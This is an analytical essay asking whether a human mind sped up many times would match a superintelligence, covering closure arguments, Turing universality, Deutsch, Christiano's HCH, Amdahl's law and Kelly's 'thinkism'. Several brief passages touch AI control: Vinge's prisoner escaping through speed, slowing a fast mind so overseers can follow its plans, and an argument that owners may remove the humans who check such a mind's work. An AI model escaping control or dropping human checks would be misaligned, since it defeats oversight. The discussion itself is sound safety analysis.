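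Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, so it isn't baffled by them, whereas people can understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. This makes consciousness a poor example of closure, although understanding a question doesn't guarantee that one can answer it. There might also be questions that people can't ask, but nobody could produce one as evidence.

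It is hard to distinguish a mystery from a problem that people haven't solved yet. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of curved spacetime. Mathematicians and physicists assembled it over the next three centuries, each building on earlier work, so the lack of a concept today is weak evidence that people could never form it. Speed would help with any concept that people can reach by steps like these. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, the limit might not matter much for safety, because a mind that never understood its own awareness could still be very good at harmful tasks such as breaking into banks.

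### Why there may be room above people

If human intelligence were close to the highest possible, human limits would apply to every mind. The way brains evolved makes this unlikely.

Biology limits the human brain in several ways. A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, and the adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), adds that nerve signals are slow, that wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as neurons are added, and that the channels in cell membranes that produce the signals are unreliable. These constraints have little to do with how useful extra intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped human brains at exactly the point where more intelligence ceased to help. Birth doesn't limit the size of a computer, and a computer can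 use as much electricity as its owners will pay for.

Skull size is probably the least convincing of these constraints. Yudkowsky points out that some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. If slightly bigger brains had been a great advantage recently, evolution could have produced them. Von Neumann's brain wasn't noticeably larger than other people's. A brain 25 per cent above average size is within the normal human range and doesn't make anyone superintelligent. If minds can be much more intelligent than people, most of the improvement must come from better design.

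Our ancestors' brains grew as they improved, which is better evidence. If a species evolved a more efficient brain but had little use for extra thinking, evolution should shrink the brain to save energy. Instead, human brains ended up about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking still brought worthwhile returns, though he allows that these may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history. The returns are also measured in surviving children, which is a poor measure of intellectual achievement (von Neumann, for example, had only one child).

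In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that we filled that role because we got there first. Evolution is slow compared with culture, and since farming began it has had only a few hundred generations to improve us. The argument is good, but it may exaggerate how close we are to the minimum intelligence needed. People with brains like ours lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so civilisation may have had to wait for a better climate or more accumulated knowledge.

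Human brains also evolved for tasks very different from modern intellectual work. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that people can play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers, and notes that most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. This is good evidence of room for improvement in arithmetic, and probably in mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence about reading and persuading other people, which human brains did evolve to do and which Vinge's prisoner would need most.

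*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) addresses why evolution hasn't found an easy way to higher intelligence, if higher intelligence is possible. It proposes that any simple change that makes people much more intelligent must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, because otherwise it would already have spread. The rule counts against smart drugs but allows for more intelligent machines. A change that doubled an early human's need for food would have been a disaster, but a similar increase in energy use would hardly matter in a data centre. Evolution also rarely produces improvements that require many changes at once, while an engineer can make them all together.

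### The spread of ability

People's brains are nearly identical in design, yet their abilities vary widely. Sotala describes a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. About 1 per cent of the general population had earned a patent, compared with 3.8 per cent of the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent in ability, 7.5 per cent of the top quarter, and 19 per cent of a group selected for one-in-10,000 ability. The top quarter was also about seven times as likely as the bottom quarter to hold a permanent post at a leading American university. Some of the difference may come from the extra help gifted children get, but these figures show no sign that more intelligence stops being useful near the top of the human range.

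*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) explains why the large effects of small differences between brains don't imply that a slightly better design would far surpass us. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. An inventor can't infer from this how long it will take to turn a home-built car that does two miles an hour into a rocket car. Human differences may be similar, if many of them come from harmful mutations that damage a design everyone shares.

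Grace was arguing against the idea that AI would cross the human range very quickly, and she thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely. Her explanation also suggests some room above the ablest living people. Everyone carries harmful mutations, so even the ablest are probably held back by a few. How much abler a person without them would be is unknown, and that person would still have the human design rather than a better one.

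### Holding more in mind at once

Sotala offers the most specific account of what a wider mind could do better. Drawing on research into human experts, he argues that expertise has two main parts. The first is a large stock of mental representations, which let an expert recognise a situation and know what matters in it. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and usually knows what to do without comparing options. The second is mental simulation, which experts use in unfamiliar situations. A firefighter might use it to work out whether a rescue harness would injure the person wearing it.

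The psychologist Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Klein suspected that the reason was working memory, because people can hold and manipulate only a few items in mind at once. One of his experts predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism, using just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The expert expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories. Less expert people could name only two factors and didn't simulate anything.

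Three factors can interact in three pairs, while 30 can interact in 435. A sped-up person could work through the 435 pairs one at a time and write down the results, but still couldn't hold them all in mind at once. Sotala points out that an emulated brain's working memory would depend on how the brain is organised, perhaps including how well it ignores irrelevant information, and not on how much memory the computer has. Enlarging working memory would therefore mean redesigning the brain.

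Sotala also thinks that modest improvements might bring large gains. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, though they probably weren't considering vastly more factors. But these "superforecasters" had ordinary human working memories, and one of their main techniques was to break a question into parts and investigate each one, which anyone with enough time could learn to do. The result therefore also supports those who think a fast human would be formidable.

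Some things may be unpredictable for any mind, because small errors grow quickly in forecasts of the weather and probably of politics too. Sotala accepts this, but sees no reason to think that people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. He also doubts that a superintelligence would need a master plan. It would only need to react to events better than its opponents, as a strong chess player does without working out the whole game in advance.

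### Two different conclusions

People draw two conclusions from the idea that speed leaves human limits in place. One is that a sped-up human would be less powerful than claimed. The other is that anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a fast human underestimates the danger. Either could be true without the other, because the first is about emulations and the second is about a different kind of mind.

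Vinge held this view to some extent. In a 1998 debate preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he wrote that sped-up emulations "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even if immortal, they would stay within the limits of their original design. He had argued in 1993 that a mind that never grows would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running a million times faster would reach that point within a few days of outside time.

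But he added in 1998 that "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist", and the prisoner in his own example escapes through speed alone. A fast mind's limits would make it harmless only if defeating people required thoughts that people can't have. That seems doubtful, because a swindler's victims usually understand the trick once somebody explains it to them.

History gives some support to the second conclusion. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, attributes humanity's dominance to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. Imagining a faster chimpanzee would be a poor way to predict what people have done to the planet. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence were based on the fast-human model, and thought that considering the nature of strong superhumanity would lead to better guesses about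 what would follow.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer shows how such a mind could defeat even careful instructions. He imagines people who serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They end up farming anteaters and releasing them beside the colonies so that there are always more to kill. The ants could neither foresee this nor understand it afterwards. In another version, the people may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop a drug against the fungus that is killing it, and many colonies die.

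Conitzer assumes a gap between AI and people as wide as the one between people and ants, but doesn't argue that such a gap will arise. He suggests that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligence may have something less extreme in mind. If language and abstraction did take people across a threshold, the comparison with ants exaggerates how helpless we would be.

Even insects can predict some human behaviour. Finney pointed out in the 1998 debate that butterflies avoid large animals, including us, and that lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. Insects correctly predict the few aspects of human behaviour that their simple models of the world cover, but a cockroach's model doesn't cover insecticide. People might likewise predict some of what a much wider mind would do, such as protecting itself or gathering resources, and fail to predict the rest.

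If such a mind's advantage is speed, the people trying to control it can slow it to their own pace, where it is like an ordinary person and they can follow its plans. Slowing it would not remove an advantage that came from having concepts people lack.

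## The view that human minds have no limit except time and memory

The opposite view is that a person could work out anything a superintelligence could, given enough time and paper. If so, machines could surpass us only in speed and memory, and a fast person with plenty of storage would be as intelligent as anything can be.

### Universal computation

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long paper tape, one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a small number of states, and a fixed table of rules determines what it does next. A typical rule is "in state 3, if the square holds a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go to state 5". Different tables make the machine do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting a list.

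Turing showed that one machine with a fixed table of rules can do what any other Turing machine does. This universal machine reads the other machine's table from its tape, looks up each rule and carries it out. Modern computers work on the same principle, which is why one laptop can play chess and run a payroll. The universal machine's table can be tiny. In 1962 Marvin Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols, so it needs at most 28 rules.

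Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. If brains and superintelligences are physical mechanisms that follow computable laws, a universal Turing machine can do whatever they do. A person can also act as a universal machine, because looking up rules and changing symbols takes no talent, only enough paper to make up for limited memory and enough time to carry out the many steps. So a person could in principle produce every answer that any superintelligence could.

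### Genius dogs

In the mailing-list post *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. He thought even dogs could perform like geniuses. Trainers would teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of a paw as the output. He guessed this would take a few months, which seems reasonable for 28 rules, since a collie called Chaser learned a thousand names. Somebody would then upload the dogs to an enormous computer, where they would run up and down a virtual tape with the instructions written along one side. The program on the tape would be either a general recipe for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

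Bostrom used twenty dogs because a bored dog makes mistakes, but twenty dogs won't all get bored at once. The group's answer is whatever most of them choose, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If each dog errs on 5 per cent of steps, independently of the others, twenty dogs fail to produce a correct majority only about once in 90 million steps. A second of brain activity might take 10^15 steps, so twenty dogs would still make about 11 million errors a second. But 40 dogs would make one error every two seconds of simulated thought, and 60 would make less than one a year. So carelessness is not a serious obstacle, as long as the mistakes are random.

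Finney first replied to Bostrom that the dogs would create a superintelligence without being one. He took this reply from critics of the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers letters in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. Finney wanted to know whether a person running a million times faster would be superintelligent when using "his own native reasoning powers".

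His second reply was that the recipe assumes somebody has already found the program, which is the hard part. Bostrom then made a bolder guess, that someone of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming could be taught in less than a week to program an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms to become superintelligent. Finney answered that he had asked the list a year earlier what they would do with an infinitely fast computer. The few who replied thought they might need only days to write an intelligent program, but Finney couldn't think of a sensible first step. One could let small programs compete and evolve until something clever appeared, but the result might be so tangled that nobody could recognise the intelligent programs in it.

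Bostrom was partly right about the program. He guessed that a simple network design and a simple learning rule might be enough, and mentioned backpropagation, which developers use to train today's language models. The central code of such a model can fit in a few hundred lines. But researchers took decades to find a design that worked well. The models also learn from trillions of words of text, so Finney's doubts about the week of teaching look justified.

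### Simulating a mind by hand

The figure of three million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought by hand is based on Bostrom's lowest estimate of what a brain computes. If a brain needs ten times as much, 10^15 operations a second, a person doing one operation a second would take about 32 million years. With a million-fold speed-up, that would be 32 calendar years, and simulating a full minute of thought would take 1,900.

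Even these figures are generous, because one operation is something like multiplying two numbers, which few people can do in a second. The person would also have to find the right sheet of paper. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one symbol per connection and 3,000 symbols per page, the stack of paper would be about 3,300 kilometres high.

If the person is an emulation, the arrangement is also so inefficient that anyone who had the program would have no reason to use a person to run it. The computer does 10^15 operations to run the person for one subjective second, and in that second the person completes one operation of the simulation. One second of simulated thought takes 10^15 of the person's operations, so the computer must do 10^30. The supercomputer El Capitan would need about 18,000 years for that, but less than a thousandth of a second if it ran the simulated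 brain directly.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood, and not merely to carry out the steps of a mind that understands it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he describes thinking as creating explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He takes this view from the philosopher Karl Popper and infers that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way.

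Deutsch believes this ability arrived in a single jump, of the kind seen in number systems. A fixed set of Roman numerals becomes useless for large enough numbers, but ten digits can express every whole number if each digit's value depends on its place. This small change in the system brings an unlimited gain, and no other system can express more whole numbers.

The astronomer Martin Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply that computers can make up for our brains' lack of speed or memory, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If our brains fall short in some way that no machine could remedy, Deutsch takes Rees to be claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the supernatural.

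In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch answered the objection that another mind might have special circuitry for concepts that ours can't form. He argued that any such circuitry would itself be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. If someone were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it.

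### Does universal computation imply universal understanding?

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, apes already have the hardware to understand quantum theory but lack the program. Human hardware may be universal too, but that doesn't by itself tell us whether the human program is the best there is. Deutsch more or less accepts this. He told the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, that a universal machine comes with almost nothing built in and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to program it. Finney had said much the same about the poodles.

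Deutsch's case therefore depends on there being only one jump. In the passages that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces, he guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there may be other levels of universality and only "tentatively" sets them aside. His number systems also suggest how there could be more than one jump, because a system can be universal over one range of things without covering anything outside it. Ten digits and place value can express every whole number, but they can't express one half until somebody adds a decimal point.

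The reply to Rees also overlooks the possibility that some part of the world has a natural explanation that a different kind of mind could understand and we couldn't. In the same way, quantum theory has an explanation even though chimpanzees can't understand it.

The artificial device is a better answer to the worry about concepts we can't form, but it concerns what people could become with extra parts, and an emulation that runs faster has none. A reader commenting on Deutsch's argument made a similar point about brain upgrades. After enough of them, the reader's future self might understand anything, but it couldn't explain it all to the present self, just as an adult couldn't explain semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten. The child could follow the rules of the logic involved, but wouldn't know what they were for.

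Differences between people also pose a problem for Deutsch's view. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and asked whether people who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain defects limit some people, but that so large a group must be held back by culture and by what they want to learn. About a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English, which gives his reply some support.

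Patel's better evidence was that identical twins who grow up in different families have similar IQs. He put the correlation at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might unconsciously respond to some unidentified trait the twins share. This is possible, but an unidentified trait could explain almost any result. Still, the twin studies show only that people differ in ability partly because of their genes, not that anyone is permanently unable to learn quantum theory.

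Deutsch's own account of prehistory implies that time and memory aren't enough for progress. He believes that people with fully capable minds lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress, because their cultures trained children never to depart from tradition. If a species could stagnate for that long, so could a single isolated emulation, even if it were capable of understanding everything. To avoid this, it would need critics or an unusually strong habit of criticising its own ideas.

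### What Deutsch infers about danger

Deutsch argues that if all thinking beings have the same range, artificial ones are people and could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He thinks it is a mistake to worry that they will run on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. In *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he accepts that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people and can do enormous harm. His remedy is a society that includes artificial people as full members and in which good ideas tend to defeat bad ones. He told Walker that the most plausible AI catastrophe would be a slave revolt.

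Pinker objected that an AI's goals are separate from its intelligence, so a very capable one needn't want freedom. Deutsch answered that in 1900 nobody could have known that the search for more electricity would lead to uranium, so a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He concluded that a creative mind can't be obedient. His example is a good reason not to restrict what a mind may think about, but, as Pinker replied, that doesn't rule out restricting its goals. A chemist can consider every element while wanting only to cure a disease.

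The claim about hardware depends on how soon people can speed up their own thinking. If an artificial mind ran at 1,000 times human speed for a year before then, it would have a head start of about a thousand years of thinking. Nobody has yet sped up a living brain, and a better computer doesn't make its owner read much faster. No human has ever had a thousand years to make plans, so "exactly as humans are" is also less reassuring than it sounds.

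### A person with copies to consult

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has explored a related idea, in which a person gets help from copies of themselves. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he imagines someone with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had such a machine too, so each copy can consult further copies. Suppose everyone works for an hour and passes on ten smaller questions, down through six levels. About 1.1 million copies would do 127 years of work between them, though nobody would work for more than an hour. One person running at 1,000 times normal speed could do the same amount of work in about six and a half weeks, using notes instead of consulting copies.

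The hope is that enough copies could reach any conclusion that a better mind could. Christiano calls the arrangement the best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic". *Towards formalizing universality* leaves open whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding.

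A problem can always be broken into steps that are easy enough, as the poodles show. But if the steps are as small as theirs, nobody involved knows what the answer means or why they should believe it. Christiano's scheme is more useful if each piece is small enough for one person to handle but large enough to make sense to them. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes one version in which each person gets between fifteen minutes and a day, and may look at as much of the problem as they have time for. An idea that makes sense only when someone holds thirty parts of it in mind at once might be lost when the problem is divided.

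Copies can also correct one another. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano supposes that one day in a million he might feel an urge to watch the world burn, and thinks that a large group of copies could make such a lapse much rarer. As with the poodles' vote, this works because the lapses are random. The group can't correct a mistake that the person makes every time, because every copy would make it too.

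Ought, a nonprofit research group, tried splitting problems among people. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for this. Mosaic has participants divide questions into smaller questions, while Relay lets them divide the work however they like. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report an experiment in which people worked on a problem in ten-minute turns. One step in a problem about prime numbers, writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, suited this format well because someone could do it in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

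In a later experiment, Ought had participants judge arguments one step at a time. The participants caught some false conclusions by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps, which is discouraging for a scheme that might need millions of steps. However, Ought expected larger trees of questions and better guidelines to help.

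Language models have done better on questions that were divided into steps. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could solve some arithmetic problems in small steps but not all at once. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* found that models performed well when they divided questions up, and that the steps they wrote better explained how they had reached their answers. But people already knew how to divide up arithmetic, while nobody knew how to divide up the discovery of general relativity before Einstein made it.

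These experiments are weaker evidence about a single fast mind than about teams. A participant given ten minutes with a stranger's notes spends much of that time working out what the stranger was doing. A sped-up person keeps the whole problem in long-term memory and can work on it for decades, so they might solve problems that a relay of people can't. But they could still hold only a few parts of the problem in mind at once.

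### Possible in principle

By 1998 Bostrom had settled on a middle position. He still held that people could in principle simulate a superintelligence step by step and so do everything it could. But he wrote that in practice it might have so much more processing power, and find so much better methods as a result, that it would be "least misleading" to call it qualitatively superior.

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and learned concepts, from fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw ability. Bostrom compared us with the Romans, who had about as much fluid intelligence as we have, so a gifted Roman child brought up today could learn to do whatever we do. He thought a superintelligence would surpass us in both kinds of intelligence, so no amount of education would make one of us its equal.

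His point about better methods explains how a difference in speed can become a difference in kind. Suppose someone wants to find the duplicates in a list of a million names. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, whereas sorting the list first takes about 20 million. A mind running a million times faster than an ordinary one could compare every pair and still finish before an ordinary mind that sorted the list. With a billion names, the fast mind would take about 17 times as long as the ordinary one. A better method can outweigh any fixed speed-up if the problem is large enough. A fast person could also learn to sort, though, so the advantage lasts only if people can't find or use the better method.

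According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's 2014 book distinguished a mind's direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a mind is well suited to doing itself. Indirect reach also includes what it could do by first creating another kind of mind. Speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others.

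For a sped-up person, designing a better mind is a far more promising route than simulating one by hand. At 1,000×, simulating one second of a mind by hand would take 32,000 calendar years, while a single calendar year would allow a thousand years of AI research. The person would still have to find the program for the better mind, and Finney's first reply would apply to them as well as to the poodles, because the better mind would be the new one rather than their own.

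## The view that thinking is rarely what holds progress back

A person sped up 1,000 times could do a thousand years of AI research in one calendar year only if the research were nothing but thinking. Researchers also have to train models and wait for the results, and a training run takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks. Some people believe most worthwhile work is like this. They think a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would spend nearly all its time waiting for experiments, machines, data and other people, so its effect on the rest of us, good or bad, would be much less than 1,000 times that of an ordinary person.

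### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, of which thinking takes a share *p* and waiting takes the rest, 1 − *p*. Speeding up the thinking by a factor of *s* cuts it to *p*/*s* but leaves the waiting as it was. The task now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so it goes faster by a factor of

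1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the task that is thinking | Gain at 10× | Gain at 1,000× | Gain at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |

However much thinking speeds up, a task can't go more than 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, where *p* is the share of its original time spent thinking. A task that is half thinking can go at most twice as fast. Raising the speed of thinking from 1,000× to 1,000,000× adds almost nothing unless the task is at least 99 per cent thinking, so if most tasks involve a fair amount of waiting, it hardly matters whether anyone can build a machine that thinks a million times faster.

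A fast mind would experience very long waits. If a project takes a human 90 days of thinking and ten days of waiting, a mind running at 1,000× would finish the thinking in about two hours of outside time. The waiting would still take ten days, which is about 27 years of subjective time.

This calculation assumes that the mind has only one project. If it worked on others while it waited, it could keep about 112 such projects going at once and finish one roughly every two hours. Each project would still take ten days, but the mind would complete a thousand times as many in a year as an ordinary researcher. It would need enough laboratories for all of them, so money and staff would limit how many it could run. Working in parallel doesn't help if each project needs the result of the one before.

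The calculation also leaves out that thinking can sometimes shorten the waiting. Suppose a researcher wants to find the weakest of 1,000 doses that kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week. Working up from the weakest dose, one at a time, could take 19 years. Starting in the middle and halving the range each week takes ten weeks. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses at once, then the 30 or so in the remaining gap, takes two weeks. Yudkowsky notes similar formal results in computer science, in which learners who choose their own questions learn at a fundamentally different rate from those who only see answers to questions already asked. But anyone with some training in statistics would find the two-week plan, so a fast mind gains only where researchers plan their experiments badly or lack the time to plan them well.

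### A year in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considers how useful extra time would be. The chamber is a room in the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people go in, the door stays shut for a day, and a year passes inside, so they live 365 times faster than everyone else.

The room has surprisingly few uses. Its occupants still age a year, so they use their time sooner but don't gain any. A student could come out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates, but would be 40 and have spent those years in what amounts to a prison. Nobody can leave early or send a message. The occupants have to bring a year's food and every tool they might need, and if a hard drive fails in the first week, they can't replace it. Researchers would also lose the colleagues who tell them they're on the wrong track, or that another field has already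 solved their problem. Taking a group along helps only partly, since groups can talk themselves into mistakes too. Gwern thinks academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years, as in one of Neal Stephenson's novels, would mostly waste their abilities.

Most computing doesn't need the room either, because a company can run 365 cheap servers outside for a day instead of one server inside for a year. Only calculations with a very long series of steps, each depending on the one before, would benefit.

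Gwern's main exception is a contest in which a head start decides the winner. A hedge fund might pay millions for a year of research before the markets open the next morning. Google might send in its Android programmers to clear a year's backlog of bugs, although someone would still have to test their work, review it and release it to phones.

The room could also age wine and cheese, or show within 28 years whether a clock will run for 10,000 years. Scientists could use it for experiments on ageing in monkeys, if they found technicians willing to live there. The room speeds up everything inside it, whereas an emulation would speed up only its own thinking and would still have to wait for the monkeys to age at the normal rate. Gwern's comparison leaves out this difference, which puts emulations at a disadvantage in biology, where the waits are often longest.

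Gwern argues that an emulation would otherwise be far better off than someone in the room. It could use the internet. At 365×, a page that loads in a second would seem to take six minutes, but that is much better than waiting for the door to open, and the emulation could switch to another task or slow itself down while it waited. Many emulations could run fast at once, because they would use the ordinary power grid and wouldn't need stocked, sealed rooms. An emulation could also change itself in ways that a person can't, and it wouldn't age, so it could earn twelve doctorates without using up the best decades of its life. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing the room. Gwern seems right about isolation and ageing, but none of these differences would make a clinical trial run faster.

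In a footnote, Gwern also uses Amdahl's law to argue that speed will be valuable. Suppose people work with narrow software tools that keep getting faster. Eventually the people's part of the work takes up nearly all the time. Any business in a hurry then gains most by replacing the people, even with a machine only slightly better at using the tools. So if a fast mind spends its time waiting for humans, its owners have a reason to remove humans from the process, including the ones who check its work.

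### Thinkism

In his blog essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because we don't have enough of the right data. Someone has to do experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider. A fast simulation of a cell might help, but people would have to check it against real cells, which live at their own pace. Kelly expects little to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears.

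The claim about physicists is too strong, since existing data can contain more than anyone has noticed, as the data on Mercury's orbit did before Einstein. But Kelly is probably right that the papers on ageing don't yet contain the answer.

Protein folding has since provided a partial test of this view. Kelly was answering a scenario in which an AI works out in a few hours how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email, and within days uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately from their chemical sequences. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, so computation replaced a lot of laboratory work. But AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

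Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if pure thought could solve structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". Six years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has built the molecular factories he had in mind. The delay doesn't refute him, because he was imagining a superintelligence doing the work, but it does suggest that structure prediction was only one of several obstacles.

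Kelly returned to the subject in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, where he says that data, experience and creativity solve problems as well as thinking does. Creativity is odd to contrast with thinking, because people have creative ideas by thinking, and a faster mind would presumably have more of them. Experience is a better example, because a sped-up surgeon could read about operations 1,000 times faster but couldn't perform them any faster.

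Kelly argues against the idea of an instant transformation. He accepts that a very capable AI would speed up science, perhaps a lot, and would ask questions that no human would think of. He doesn't estimate the size of the speedup, so his argument is compatible with a century of progress in ten years.

### What has happened so far

Another critic, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued in a post on Econlib (2013) that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. People can imagine a mind that makes itself smarter and smarter, he said, but clever adults don't get smarter as they age, even if they study intelligence for a living. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

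Caplan was writing about self-improvement, and his readers gave good answers on that subject. People can't edit their own brains, but a program might be able to edit its own code, and even if self-improvement levels off, it may do so far above the human level. One reader asked whether he would have said "I'll believe it when I see it" about the first atomic bomb.

Hanson had already applied this principle to speed on the Extropians email list (1998). He pointed out that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in economic growth, while growth had risen greatly over the hundred thousand years before that, when brains ran at the same speed. He also wrote that there have always been many more ideas than people can put into practice, and that how fast society can absorb changes has long been a limit.

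Finney replied that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. This is a good reply, because under Amdahl's law, speeding up a small part of the work makes little difference. We should therefore expect the same growth figures whether or not thinking is the main bottleneck. Hanson still expected artificial minds to change a lot. In the same year he predicted that the world economy, which now doubles in about two decades, would eventually double in a month to a year. He thought this would happen because machines could supply unlimited numbers of skilled workers, whatever speed each ran at.

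In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably die within days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and other people. Chollet concluded that a better brain on its own wouldn't achieve much more, because its environment would limit it.

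An emulated scientist would already have had a human upbringing and could bring a library along, so the octopus isn't a close comparison. But Chollet's argument does raise a long-run problem. At 1,000×, the rest of the world's scientists would publish one day's work every 2.7 subjective years. After the first few subjective centuries, the emulation would have read everything relevant and would rely almost entirely on its own ideas. Running a whole community of emulations at the same speed would give it colleagues, but the case would then involve a fast civilisation instead of one person.

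### How much does more intelligence add?

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking the same question about intelligence. He called the amount that extra intelligence adds the "marginal returns to intelligence".

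Amodei expects other things to hold work back once intelligence is plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Laws and habits restrict how people can use a discovery, and some things are physically impossible. In chaotic systems, small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by only 20.

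Amodei imagines an AI much more capable than a sped-up person, with millions of copies that are each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even so, he predicts only about a tenfold speed-up in biology, or 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average speeds are similar. Instruments and experiments have to go through several rounds, each with its own delay. If those delays add up to two or three years, a century of progress can't happen in one year, but a decade still leaves plenty of time for parallel work.

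He thinks the delays won't be worse. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill is scarcer than equipment. He also thinks many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

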